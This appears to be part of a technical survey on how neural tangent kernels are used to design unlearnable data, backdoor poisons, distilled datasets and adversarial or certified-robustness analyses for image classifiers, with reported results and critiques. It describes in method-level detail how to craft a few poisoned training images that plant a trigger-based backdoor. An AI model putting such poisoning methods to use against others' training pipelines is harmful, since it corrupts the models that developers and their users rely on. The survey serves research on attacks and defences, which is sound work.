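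*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) modifies Fu and colleagues' method by designing the noise to withstand random changes instead of worst-case ones. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe ARMOR, a 2025 method that aims to make noise withstand image augmentation. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) instead aims to make adversarially trained models less resistant to adversarial examples. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, NTGA has this effect too, but only slightly.

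Hapuarachchi and Xiong propose strengthening NTGA with an adversarially trained surrogate and with noise that is harder to separate linearly. The first change would not be simple, because NTGA's formula assumes fixed training images, whereas adversarial training changes them at every step in response to the current weights. The designer would need a new formula, or would have to simulate the training and lose the main advantage of using the kernel.

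Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that owners can't change their data after publishing it, so the noise has to withstand future countermeasures as well as current ones. If current methods fail, a developer can keep the images until a better one appears.

### Attempts at a guarantee

Tests against known countermeasures can't show that data will remain unlearnable, so some researchers have looked for proofs. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) certifies an upper bound on the clean accuracy of any classifier whose weights lie in a specified region. The bound doesn't apply if a developer's training ends outside that region, and the data owner can't control where it ends.

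Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to protect data against every training method at once. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier on a given data distribution, and it is above zero when similar images can have different labels. They estimate it with a kernel based on the distance between images, not on a network's gradients. For each image, they compute the similarity-weighted share of each class among the other images. The estimated error is one minus the largest share, averaged over all images. They perturb the images by projected gradient ascent to raise this estimate.

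They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with half the images perturbed. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2% accuracy, and adding images perturbed by existing methods raised it to 92.5%. Adding their own perturbed images lowered it to 69.7%. Their noise evidently interferes with learning from the clean images, while noise from other methods mostly does not.

The proof supports a much weaker claim than the experiment does. It shows that the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data will not fall, but not that it will rise by any minimum amount. The Bayes error of the perturbed data doesn't limit accuracy on clean images either. If the noise blurs two classes symmetrically across their boundary, the Bayes error rises but the best boundary doesn't move, so a model that finds it still classifies clean images correctly.

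The estimate is also hard to trust for photographs. The bound on its error includes a term proportional to 1/(√n σ^(d/2)), where n is the number of images, d is the number of values in each image and σ is the distance over which images count as similar. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images compared pixel by pixel with σ = 0.5, this term is about 10⁴⁶⁰ times a constant.

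## What do kernel-designed backdoor examples show about networks?

Hayase and Oh designed backdoor examples with three kernels and tested them on the same kind of network, so their study is the best available comparison of kernels as surrogates for networks.

### Ten added images

The attacker in this study adds a few images to the training set instead of altering existing ones, and gives each the target label. The attacker chooses the added images so that kernel regression, fitted to these and the clean images, gives the target label to held-out images with the trigger and the correct label to those without it.

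Hayase and Oh used two CIFAR-10 classes, trucks and deer, which are easy to tell apart and therefore relatively hard to backdoor. The target model was WideResNet-34-5, a residual network with about 10 million parameters. For comparison, they trained the model with ordinary backdoor examples, which were randomly chosen trucks with the trigger added and the label changed to "deer". The success rate is the share of new trucks with the trigger that the model classifies as deer.

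| Added images | Designed, kernel's success rate | Designed, network's success rate | Ordinary, network's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

With no added images the rate is 5.5%. It takes about 300 ordinary examples to match 30 designed ones.

The number of added images matters because a developer may check a random sample of the data by eye. The training set had about 8,000 images, so a check of 100 would find at least one added image about 12% of the time if there were 10 of them, and about 71% of the time if there were 100. A person who saw one would probably notice the wrong label, since this is not a clean-label attack and the image shows a truck labelled as a deer.

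The advantage of the designed examples varies. With a different trigger, ten of them reached only 36.0%, against 9.8% for ordinary ones. On two ImageNet classes and a pretrained network called ConvNeXt, the figures were 96% and 74%. When ConvNeXt trained from scratch, a single ordinary example was enough for 46%, so some networks are easy to backdoor without any kernel. (The ImageNet figures come from only 50 test images.)

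All of these experiments use two classes. The WideResNet had no batch normalization, a standard component of residual networks that the kernel software did not support. Hayase and Oh say the main limitation is the cubic complexity of the kernel calculation. The attacker also knows the architecture and, in the main experiments, all the training data. When the attacker had only a quarter of the data, the success rate fell from 96.3% to 73.4%. Hayase and Oh report ten added images for both the 96.3% result and the 72.1% result above, so something else must have differed.

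### Three kernels, one network

The most informative experiment keeps the rest of the method fixed and changes only the kernel. These are the network's success rates with ten added images:

| Kernel used in the design | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Empirical kernel after training on clean data | 72.1% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 23.1% |
| Empirical kernel at initialization | 11.3% |
| None (ordinary examples) | 21.3% |

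Each of the three sets of designed images worked well on the kernel that produced it, so the differences between them come from how well each kernel predicts the network's response. By this measure, the infinite-width kernel was hardly better than no kernel, and the kernel at initialization was worse than none. Neither kernel depends on the labels, but the kernel at initialization also has random error from a single draw of the weights. That error can be large, as Arora and colleagues found when an untrained network's kernel barely distinguished aeroplanes from cars.

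Hayase and Oh also designed backdoors using kernels taken from intermediate points in training. The backdoors' success rose sharply when the kernel was taken after a single epoch, and kept rising with later kernels until the network converged. Fort and colleagues and Long had earlier found the same pattern in the accuracy of trained kernels. The backdoor result is stronger evidence for someone designing perturbations, because it concerns the response to changed training data, and the network was trained again on the poisoned data after the kernel was fixed.

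Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, fitted a classifier to a normalized version of the trained kernel and compared its confidence in the correct class with the network's, image by image. The rank correlation was at least 0.70 for all eight combinations of network and dataset. It was 0.78 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which means that the two models put about 89% of image pairs in the same order. For a network with a backdoor, the correlation was lower, at 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on images with the trigger. So even a trained kernel is less accurate for the behaviour that a backdoor attacker cares about.

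### The influence of one added example

Kernel regression gives an exact formula for the effect of adding one example. Let f be the prediction from the clean inputs X, and let the added example have input p and label y_p. Define the leftover similarity

R(x, p) = K(x, p) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, p).

The subtracted term is itself a kernel regression. It estimates the similarity between x and p from the similarities between p and the clean inputs. At a clean training input this estimate is exact, so R is zero there. We can therefore add any multiple of R(x, p) to f(x) without disturbing the fit to the clean labels. The right multiple is the one that moves the prediction at p from f(p) to y_p, which gives

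change in f(x) = (y_p − f(p)) · R(x, p) / R(p, p).

The result is a weighted sum of similarities that fits every label, old and new, so it must be the new kernel regression.

Suppose p is almost identical to a clean image with label −1, but y_p is +1. The first factor is then about 2, its maximum when the model's output for p is already near ±1. The ratio can be much larger. R(x, p) is the inner product of the parts of the two feature lists that no combination of clean images can reproduce. If p differs from a clean image by a small change of size δ, this part of its feature list has length proportional to δ. The numerator is then proportional to δ and the denominator to δ², so the ratio grows as 1/δ as δ shrinks.

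A model with two features illustrates this. The first feature is +1 for deer and −1 for trucks, and the second is 0 in clean images and 1 in images with the trigger. Fitting the clean labels requires a first weight of 1. If a truck whose second feature is δ is added to the training data and labelled as a deer, the model can fit it only if the second weight is 2/δ. The model's output for a truck with the full trigger is then −1 + 2/δ, which is +1 for δ = 1 and +7 for δ = 0.25.

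The extra strength is useful because the trigger does not affect every image's features in the same way. If some truck's response to the trigger overlaps only 30% with that of the added image, its output is −0.4 for δ = 1 but +1.4 for δ = 0.25. (The 1/δ growth requires a smooth kernel. With the ReLU kernel from earlier, the denominator shrinks only as δ and the ratio levels off.)

The designed images fit this account. Each one differed more from its nearest clean image when the search could add more images, presumably because each test image could then have a closer match. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports a consistent result for an ordinary attack. As the trigger in a ResNet-18's training images became stronger, the attack's success rate peaked and then declined.

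### Why the kernel promises more than the network delivers

One designed image gives 85.2% success on the kernel but only 11.0% on the network. Hayase and Oh leave this gap as an open problem, but the influence formula suggests a reason. In the two-feature model, the second weight has to reach 2/δ, and the relevant eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is about δ²/2. When δ is very small, the weights therefore have to move a long way and training takes a very long time.

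Both make the kernel approximation worse, as in the earlier example of two inputs 1° apart with opposite labels. The examples that influence the kernel most are therefore the ones for which a finite network is least likely to match it. When more images are added, each can be less extreme, and the gap between kernel and network shrinks from 74 percentage points with one image to 6 with thirty.

With one added image, however, the attack on the network succeeded on 0.2% of the images used in the design and 11.0% of new ones, the reverse of ordinary overfitting. Hayase and Oh suspect that a network's predictions are harder to change near its training points.

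### The Laplace kernel

Hayase and Oh ran the same search on the Laplace kernel, e^(−d/σ) for two inputs a distance d apart, to find out whether every kernel is this easy to backdoor. One added image gave 100% success on the NTK, measured on the images used in the design, while ten added images gave 11% success on the Laplace kernel. Accuracy on clean images was 93% for both.

They attribute the difference to how the kernels behave when inputs are far apart. Suppose one input has length 1 and a second is displaced from it by a distance s, at a right angle to the first. The one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel is then 1 − φ/π + s/2π, where φ is the angle between the inputs. The table compares this with a Laplace kernel with σ = 6.33, the value they used in their comparison with a deeper network's NTK.

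| Distance s | NTK | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.0000001 |

The NTK grows because a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles. A large kernel value does not guarantee a large influence, since the formula uses only the leftover similarity. The paper therefore also uses an artificial dataset in which the two classes form long parallel lines of points, with one mislabelled point added near the middle of one line. The trigger changed the prediction for every point on that line with the NTK, but for only one point with the Laplace kernel, where the added point had almost no effect more than 10 units away.

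The contrast between the two kernels explains only a limited amount about networks. It depends on inputs of different lengths, since the two kernels are known to be closely related on inputs of equal length. It also compares kernels rather than networks. The WideResNet did not share the NTK's extreme weakness to a single image, though ConvNeXt trained from scratch did, with 100% success from one designed example.

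### Why the infinite-width kernel was good enough for NTGA

Yuan and Wu's noise transferred well from an infinite-width kernel to ResNet18, but the same type of kernel was almost useless for designing backdoors. The two tasks differ in several ways, and no experiment separates the effects of those differences.

NTGA changes every image, and much of its effect comes from a simple pattern shared by all images of a class, so the kernel only has to produce some pattern of this kind. Ten poisoned images among 8,000 can't outweigh the clean ones, so their effect has to depend on their exact position relative to the clean images.

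That requires more precision than the infinite-width kernel is likely to have. In the two-feature model with δ = 0.1, the added image's similarity to itself is 1.01, and the clean images account for 1.00 of it. The remaining 0.01 determines the influence, and a 1% error in the kernel can be just as large. NTGA works best for short training times, when the prediction is close to a plain sum of similarities and doesn't depend on a comparable cancellation.

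Training time may partly explain the backdoor result. Hayase and Oh use the formula for a fully trained network, and NTGA's noise was also weakest with that formula. An infinite-width kernel with a finite training time might produce better backdoor examples. They don't report trying it, so 23.1% may not be the best the infinite-width kernel can do.

### Backdoors and feature learning

A fixed kernel also can't develop a new feature that responds to the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how much this matters in a one-unit model that adds a squared feature to a linear function. The data come from two bell-shaped clusters, and the attacker shifts and relabels a fraction π of one cluster. As π shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) without the squared feature, which is their version of lazy training,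 but only as π^(−1/4) with it. If the attacker controls a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger without the squared feature and about 3.2 times stronger with it.

The proof assumes that the learned feature points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained an actual network in both regimes on three image datasets, and feature learning lowered the required strength at every fraction they tried.

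Seddik and Seddik find the lazy model harder to backdoor than the network, whereas Hayase and Oh found the kernel far easier to backdoor. The results are compatible because Hayase and Oh designed their images to exploit one particular kernel, while Seddik and Seddik apply the same kind of shift to both models. A defender who tests a lazy model against ordinary triggers may therefore overestimate how well a real network resists them.

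Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The backdoor worked 2.4% of the time at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77.2% at 0.03. Larger learning rates usually take networks further from the kernel regime, so this result is consistent with the backdoor working better outside that regime. But the network trained at the lower rate was also less accurate on clean images (84.9% against 88.9%), so it may simply have learned less overall.

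### What kernels say about detection

A defender can use the kernel to trace a suspicious prediction back to the training data. Engel and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a trigger in a tenth of the images, then found the five training images most similar to each test image under the trained network's kernel. They flagged the test image if at least three of the five were poisoned. This flagged every test image with the trigger, and 99.99% of the flagged images had it. With a kernel built from the last layer's features alone, only 1.65% of flagged images had the trigger. The method requires knowing which training images are poisoned, so it can help only after the poisoning has been discovered.

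*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier detector that needs only the model's outputs. It brightens an image by multiplying all its pixel values and flags the image if the predicted label doesn't change. The paper cites NTK research for its supporting theorem, but the theorem assumes a different, distance-based kernel and nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones, so the support for the detector comes from its experiments.

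Granziol and Flynn look for backdoors in the input Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss in the pixels instead of the weights. They analyse linear regression on random data, which involves no NTK. For a trigger of strength α in a fraction θ of the data, and without regularization, the average output on a new input with the trigger is

2α²θ / (1 + α²θ).

For small θ, the effect is proportional to α²θ, the same combination that governs Seddik and Seddik's model without feature learning. In linear regression, the input Hessian has a single direction, that of the weights, and poisoning tilts it towards the trigger. In a simple classifier for handwritten digits, the trigger was plainly visible in the leading eigenvector, but in deep networks it disappeared from that eigenvector at poisoned fractions that still gave a working backdoor. Granziol and Flynn state that their theory does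 not extend to deep networks.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, tries to explain this lag with kernel regression. Suppose m nearly identical poisoned examples dominate the prediction at a test image with the trigger. Their effect on the output at first grows in proportion to m and then levels off. The main part of the curvature at that image is

curvature = q × (change in output)²,

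where q is the squared gradient of the kernel between the test image and the poisoned examples, divided by the squared kernel. Halving the effect therefore cuts the curvature to a quarter. For a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ and a distance r between the test image and the poisoned examples, q is r²/ℓ⁴. As r approaches zero, the backdoor keeps its full effect while the curvature disappears, so a test based on curvature can't find it.

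Granziol presents kernel regression as an exact model of wide networks, but this hidden regime depends on the Gaussian kernel. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU NTK and inputs of length 1, q tends to 1 + 1/(4π²), or about 1.03, as the two inputs approach each other. The NTK depends on input length and has a kink where the two inputs coincide, so its gradient does not vanish. The curvature of this NTK would still reveal the backdoor.

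The argument is stronger if the Gaussian kernel compares a trained network's internal features instead of pixels. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, Granziol found that adding the trigger reduced the distance between each non-target class's average features and the target class to 20% to 30% of its original value. No one has measured how small r must be for a backdoor to escape detection in such a network.

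### Penalizing sensitivity to the input

Granziol also analyses a defence that adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This discourages the steep response that a backdoor requires. For kernel regression, Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less well, so the defence reduces accuracy.

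The table shows clean accuracy and backdoor success for a 110-layer residual network with 2% of its data poisoned and randomly cropped and flipped images:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Backdoor success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Backdoor success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

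At 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminates the backdoor, but accuracy is about 6 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for longer recovers 4 of those points but also brings the backdoor back, giving 79.1% accuracy and 70.7% backdoor success. A weaker penalty gives almost the same result in a fifth of the time. Elsewhere in the table, longer training slightly improves the trade-off, adding about 1.4 points of accuracy at 82% backdoor success.

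Granziol describes some of the penalized networks as immune to poisoning, but these figures don't support that claim if the developer keeps training. Granziol also concludes that no defence can remove poisoning without reducing expressive power, but the proof covers only this penalty.

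## Can the kernel be used to design training data that helps the learner?

Yuan and Wu search for changes to the training images that maximize the held-out loss of kernel regression. Using the same gradients to minimize this loss instead can make a model more accurate. Researchers have used this idea to condense a large training set into a few images, and to look for training sets that make models more robust to adversarial inputs.

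### Kernel inducing points

Dataset distillation means replacing a large training set with a few synthetic examples that train a model almost as well. Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, introduced a method for this called kernel inducing points (KIP). It optimizes a small set of inputs X_s with labels y_s to minimize

½ |y − K(X, X_s) (K(X_s, X_s) + ρI)⁻¹ y_s|²,

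where X and y are real training images and their labels, and ρ is a small regularization constant. This is the squared error that kernel regression makes on the real images after fitting only the small set. The search has four steps:

1. Start from a few real images of each class.
2. Draw a random batch of other real training images.
3. Fit kernel regression to the small set and compute its error on the batch.
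4. Differentiate the error with respect to every pixel in the small set, and optionally its labels, update them, and return to step 2.

There is no perturbation budget, so the images can change as much as the search requires.

A linear model shows why so few examples can be enough. If regression on a huge dataset gives the weights w, training on a single example with input w/|w|² and label 1 gives the same weights, because gradient descent from zero can only move along that input and stops at w. With ten outputs, ten examples are enough. A wide network is also linear in its weights, but its features are its derivatives with respect to those weights. The designer can choose an image's pixels but can't set its features directly, so a few images usually only approximate the full dataset.

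*On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that small distilled sets exist for regularized kernel regression. The proof assumes a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. The Laplace kernel has this property but the ReLU NTK does not, so the proof doesn't cover KIP's usual kernels.

### From the kernel to a finite network

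The first KIP experiments used simple kernels, such as that of a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, moved to a four-layer convolutional kernel with pooling. They then trained the corresponding finite network, with 1,024 channels, on the distilled images. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10:

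| Images per class | Kernel, best distilled set | Kernel, set used for the network | Network, same set | Network, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 59.1% | 49.9% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 52.1% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 73.1% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The kernel reached higher accuracy with ten distilled images than with 1,280 random ones, which gave 58.1%. With all 50,000 training images, it reached 83.2%. The sets that work best for the kernel have optimized labels as well as optimized images. Networks benefit less from optimized labels, so the networks here were trained on sets with ordinary labels.

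Moving from the kernel to the network costs 9.2 percentage points with one image per class and about 4.5 with ten or fifty. The gap shrinks as the network gets wider, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100 the loss is much worse. With one image per class, accuracy drops from 33.8% on the kernel to 15.7% on the network. (The network results also depend on more than the distilled images, because Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 real images to choose the learning rate, the regularization and the stopping point.)

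KIP uses the formula for a fully trained network, which gave the weakest attacks in Yuan and Wu's experiments. Using this formula is less of a problem for KIP because the user trains on at most a few hundred images and can easily fit them all. Finite networks also follow the kernel most closely when the training set is small.

This result is better evidence for the kernel than NTGA's success against ResNet18. Simple noise can lower a network's accuracy whether or not the kernel predicts the network's behaviour, but images that raise accuracy on clean photographs must contain information about those photographs. Other distillation methods produce such images without a kernel, though, so the result doesn't show that the NTK is necessary.

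The distilled images depend on one another. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some at random, accuracy fell by a larger fraction than when they removed natural images, much as NTGA's noise lost its effect when Yuan and Wu computed it one image at a time. The images don't have to look natural. Nguyen, Chen and Lee fixed 90% of the pixels as random noise and optimized only the rest. A fully connected network trained on 10,000 such images reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.5% for the same number of intact natural images. They suggest this as a way to share useful data while revealing less of the originals.

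### Computing cost

KIP inverts only a small matrix, with one row per distilled image. Most of the computation goes into the kernel entries. A fully connected kernel depends only on the two images' lengths and inner product, whereas a convolutional kernel with pooling compares every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other.

With 100 distilled images and a batch of 5,000 real ones, each update requires computing about 500,000 kernel entries. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that one update takes about 460 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand updates would take more than five days, and their maximum of 50,000 would take about nine months. They used hundreds of processors in parallel.

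Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation using Random Feature Approximation*, cut the time per update to 2.4 seconds by replacing the NTK with the covariance kernel of untrained networks. They approximated this kernel by passing each image through eight random networks with 4,096 outputs each and taking inner products of the resulting 32,768-number vectors. The networks process each image once rather than once per pair, so the time grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of distilled images.

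They also changed the loss on the real images from squared error to cross-entropy. If the correct label is 1, squared error gives a loss of 16 for an output of 5, which classifies the image correctly, and only 4 for an output of −1, which classifies it incorrectly. Training on a few images can't make the learner fit every real image, so it makes sense to use those few to correct its wrong answers.

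Finite networks trained on these images reached 53.6%, 66.3% and 71.1% on CIFAR-10 with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than with KIP's images. The covariance kernel, which ignores the training of all layers but the last, therefore produced images at least as good as KIP's for training whole networks. Loo and colleagues credit the new loss for most of their improvement in kernel regression, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel. But it suggests that distillation is not very sensitive to the choice of kernel, unlike the backdoor attacks of Hayase and Oh.

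### Features from trained networks

In *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022) take their kernel from networks that learn features. They keep a pool of networks at different stages of training on the current distilled images. At each step, they draw one network, freeze every layer except the last, and solve for the last layer by kernel regression. They use this solution to update the images, then train the whole network for one more step. On CIFAR-100 with one image per class, the method reached 23.4% accuracy in 38 seconds. Trajectory matching, which uses no kernel and designs images that move a network's weights along the same path as real data would, took 3,805 seconds to reach 24.0%.

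The next table shows how well the images transfer to other networks, with ten images per class from CIFAR-10. Batch normalization is a common component that rescales the values inside a network during training.

| Target network | KIP | Trajectory matching | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's default convolutional network | 62.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Convolutional, no normalization | 58.2% | 41.6% | 65.5% |
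| AlexNet, no normalization | 57.2% | 34.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet, batch normalization | 45.8% | 42.9% | 57.7% |
| VGG, batch normalization | 30.1% | 46.6% | 59.4% |

KIP's images transfer well to networks without normalization but are less than half as useful on VGG, probably because KIP's kernel describes a network without normalization layers. Zhou and colleagues use batch normalization in their own networks, yet their images work just as well on networks without it. Most of their advantage probably comes from using many networks with different, partly trained features.

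In *Dataset Distillation with Convexified Implicit Gradients*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2023) use the classical shortcut of differentiating the end point of training, and make the problem convex by training with the frozen NTK of a finite network. With one image per class, they report relative accuracy gains of 37% on CIFAR-100 and 108% on a reduced-resolution ImageNet over the previous best results.

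### Dataset distillation in 2026

Recent results cast doubt on how much distilled images contribute on large datasets. Many methods now pair the images with soft labels, lists of class probabilities from a network trained on the full dataset. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods with randomly chosen real photographs from ImageNet-1K. With 50 images per class and several soft labels per image, training on the random photographs gave 58.1% accuracy, the same as the best distilled set. Training on the full dataset with the same amount of computation gave 62.5%.

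With ordinary labels, the random photographs gave 28.5%. RDED, which builds its images from patches of real photographs, was the only one of the five methods to do better, with 38.5%. Carefully selected whole photographs did about as well as RDED at this size, and better at 100 images per class.

Dey and colleagues tested four more methods on a smaller dataset, and none of the nine uses the NTK. KIP's results on CIFAR-10 don't have the same weakness, because its images gave much higher accuracy than random ones with ordinary labels. But the 2021 experiments had already shown how much labels can affect accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues kept 50 real images per class and optimized only the labels, the kernel reached 65.9% accuracy. With ordinary labels, it reached only 51.5%, even with 64 random images per class.

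### Altering test images

The kernel formula is also differentiable in the pixels of the test image. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use this to compute adversarial examples without training a network. If x has the correct label c, which is +1 or −1, and no pixel may change by more than ε, the altered image is

x − ε · c · sign(slope of f_t(x) in each pixel of x).

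The formula for the slope is the prediction formula with K(x, X) replaced by its derivative. An attacker needs the training data and the architecture but not the trained weights. In the earlier two-point example, rotating the test input by +15° has the same effect as rotating both training inputs by −15°, because only the angles between inputs matter.

Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks to tell cars from planes. The loss gradients with respect to the pixels, computed from the network and from the kernel, pointed in very similar directions throughout training. Adversarial examples computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%.

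Demontis and colleagues found this kind of gradient alignment important for transfer, but Yuan and Wu did not measure it. However, the networks were close to the theory's ideal conditions, and the slopes were taken with respect to test pixels. The slope with respect to a training pixel also depends on how the training images' similarities to one another change with that pixel.

The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix help to explain why the networks are vulnerable. After full training, the prediction is a sum of one term per eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ:

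fᵢ(x) = K(x, X) vᵢ (vᵢ · y) / λᵢ.

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each term as a separate feature. They call a feature useful if its sign predicts the label of new images, and robust if it still does so after an attack on that feature. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but not robust, and their pixel patterns looked like noise. They may lack robustness because dividing by a small λᵢ magnifies small changes in similarity.

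Training first learns the features with large eigenvalues, which are more robust, so a network becomes more accurate but less robust as training continues. But keeping only the robust features did not produce a model that was both accurate and robust. Adversarial training changes the kernel itself. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed faster at first under adversarial training than under ordinary training, then settled earlier, with more of its weight on the 20 largest eigenvalues.

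### Robustness from the training data alone

Adversarial training is slow because the developer has to attack the model at every step. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to do this work once, while building the dataset, so that anyone could train a robust model on it in the ordinary way. Their method, adv-KIP, adds an attack to each step of KIP. It alters the real images to maximize the kernel's loss, then updates the training set to minimize the loss on these altered images.

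On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, a fully connected NTK fitted to 40,000 original images had 98.5% accuracy on clean images and 0.07% under attack. After optimization, the figures were 97.7% and 42.9%. (*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports a very different picture for kernels in general. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) finds them more robust than ordinary networks and comparable with adversarially trained ones, so the choice of kernel may matter a great deal.)

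Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on an optimized version of CIFAR-10. The table shows their accuracy with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, some of which don't use gradients.

| Model | Clean images | Gradient attack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, after adversarial training instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected kernel | 60.1% | 36.3% | – | – |
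| Small convolutional network | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 68.9% | 49.1% | 0.9% | 19.0% |
| VGG11 | 74.9% | 53.2% | 0.3% | 24.1% |
| ResNet20 | 81.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.4% |

Three of the four networks seem very robust under the gradient attack, but AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all of them to almost zero. The networks had become extremely confident on nearly every test image, so the loss hardly changes around a correctly classified image, and its gradient no longer shows how to change the image to cause an error. Misclassified versions of the image still exist nearby, and an attack that doesn't rely on this gradient finds them.

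Adv-KIP's objective allows this failure because it measures robustness with a gradient attack, so a training set can score well by making the gradient useless to the attack. Tsilivis and colleagues confirmed that the gradients shrank during the optimization. They found the same collapse with a dataset made without kernels, which Ilyas and colleagues had derived from an adversarially trained network in 2019. A small convolutional network trained on a version of it had 52.9% accuracy under the gradient attack but 0.0% under AutoAttack.

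The gradient-attack column is more informative about transfer than the failed defence. Wide fully connected networks, which match the kernel's architecture, did as well as the kernel or better. The other networks' results ranged from 0.2% to 67.0%, so the kernel's 36.3% did not predict them well. Of the networks trained on the optimized images, ResNet20 had the highest clean accuracy but gained none of the kernel's resistance to the gradient attack. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that ResNet20 learns features unlike those of a fully connected kernel.

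## Can the kernel prove that a perturbation will not change a prediction?

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is robust, because a better search might still find a perturbation that changes it. A certificate has to cover every perturbation in the budget, and there are infinitely many when pixels can change by any amount up to a limit. Nobody can train a network on each one, but the kernel formula expresses the trained prediction through similarities between inputs, and we can bound those similarities for all allowed inputs at once.

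Suppose a model trained on clean data gives x a positive output. Whether a perturbation can change the predicted class depends on the lowest output that any allowed training set could produce. An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, because the minimum can't be higher than the output the attack achieved. A certificate gives a lower bound, and if that bound is above zero, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted class.

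### Replacing training by a list of conditions

Gosch and colleagues call their method QPCert. Earlier poisoning certificates for neural networks treated the trained model as a black box. Certificates that use knowledge of how the model learns existed only for simpler methods, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. QPCert has four steps:

1. Replace the wide network by a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the network's NTK as its kernel.
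2. Replace the SVM's training by its optimality conditions. The output is Σ yᵢαᵢK(x, xᵢ), and each training example must be in one of three states: αᵢ = 0 and yᵢf(xᵢ) is at least 1, αᵢ is between 0 and C and yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1, or αᵢ = C and yᵢf(xᵢ) is at most 1. Any weights that satisfy these conditions solve the training problem, so there is no need to simulate training.
3. Compute a lower and an upper limit for every kernel entry over all allowed inputs.
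4. Minimize the output at x over all weights and kernel entries that satisfy these conditions and limits.

For step 3, suppose an attacker may change every entry of two inputs x and x′ by up to δ. Their inner product then changes by at most

δ(|x|₁ + |x′|₁) + dδ²,

where |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries and d is the number of entries. Gosch and colleagues carry these limits through the kernel formula. The limits can be wide. For centred images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, Yuan and Wu's budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 27% of an image's squared length.

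Step 4 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables are binary, meaning they can only be 0 or 1. Here the binary variables record which state each training example is in. Commercial solvers can find the exact minimum of such a program, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. With m labelled examples, QPCert has 2m binary variables and (m + 1)² + 5m variables in total. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would have 100,000 binary variables and about 2.5 billion variables in total.

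### The step that loosens the bound

The conditions contain products αⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) of two unknown numbers, which a linear program can't represent. QPCert replaces each product with a new variable Zᵢⱼ that can take any value between αⱼ times the kernel entry's lower and upper limits. The program then allows combinations of kernel entries that no single training set could produce. This can only lower the minimum, so every certificate remains valid, but the program may fail to certify some safe predictions.

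The earlier two-point example shows how much this can matter. The training inputs are at 0° with label +1 and 60° with label −1, the new input is at 20°, and the kernel is the ReLU kernel worked out by hand. If C is large, say 10, the two weights are always equal, so the prediction stays positive as long as the new input is closer to the positive example. An attacker who can turn each training input by up to 10° therefore can't make the prediction negative.

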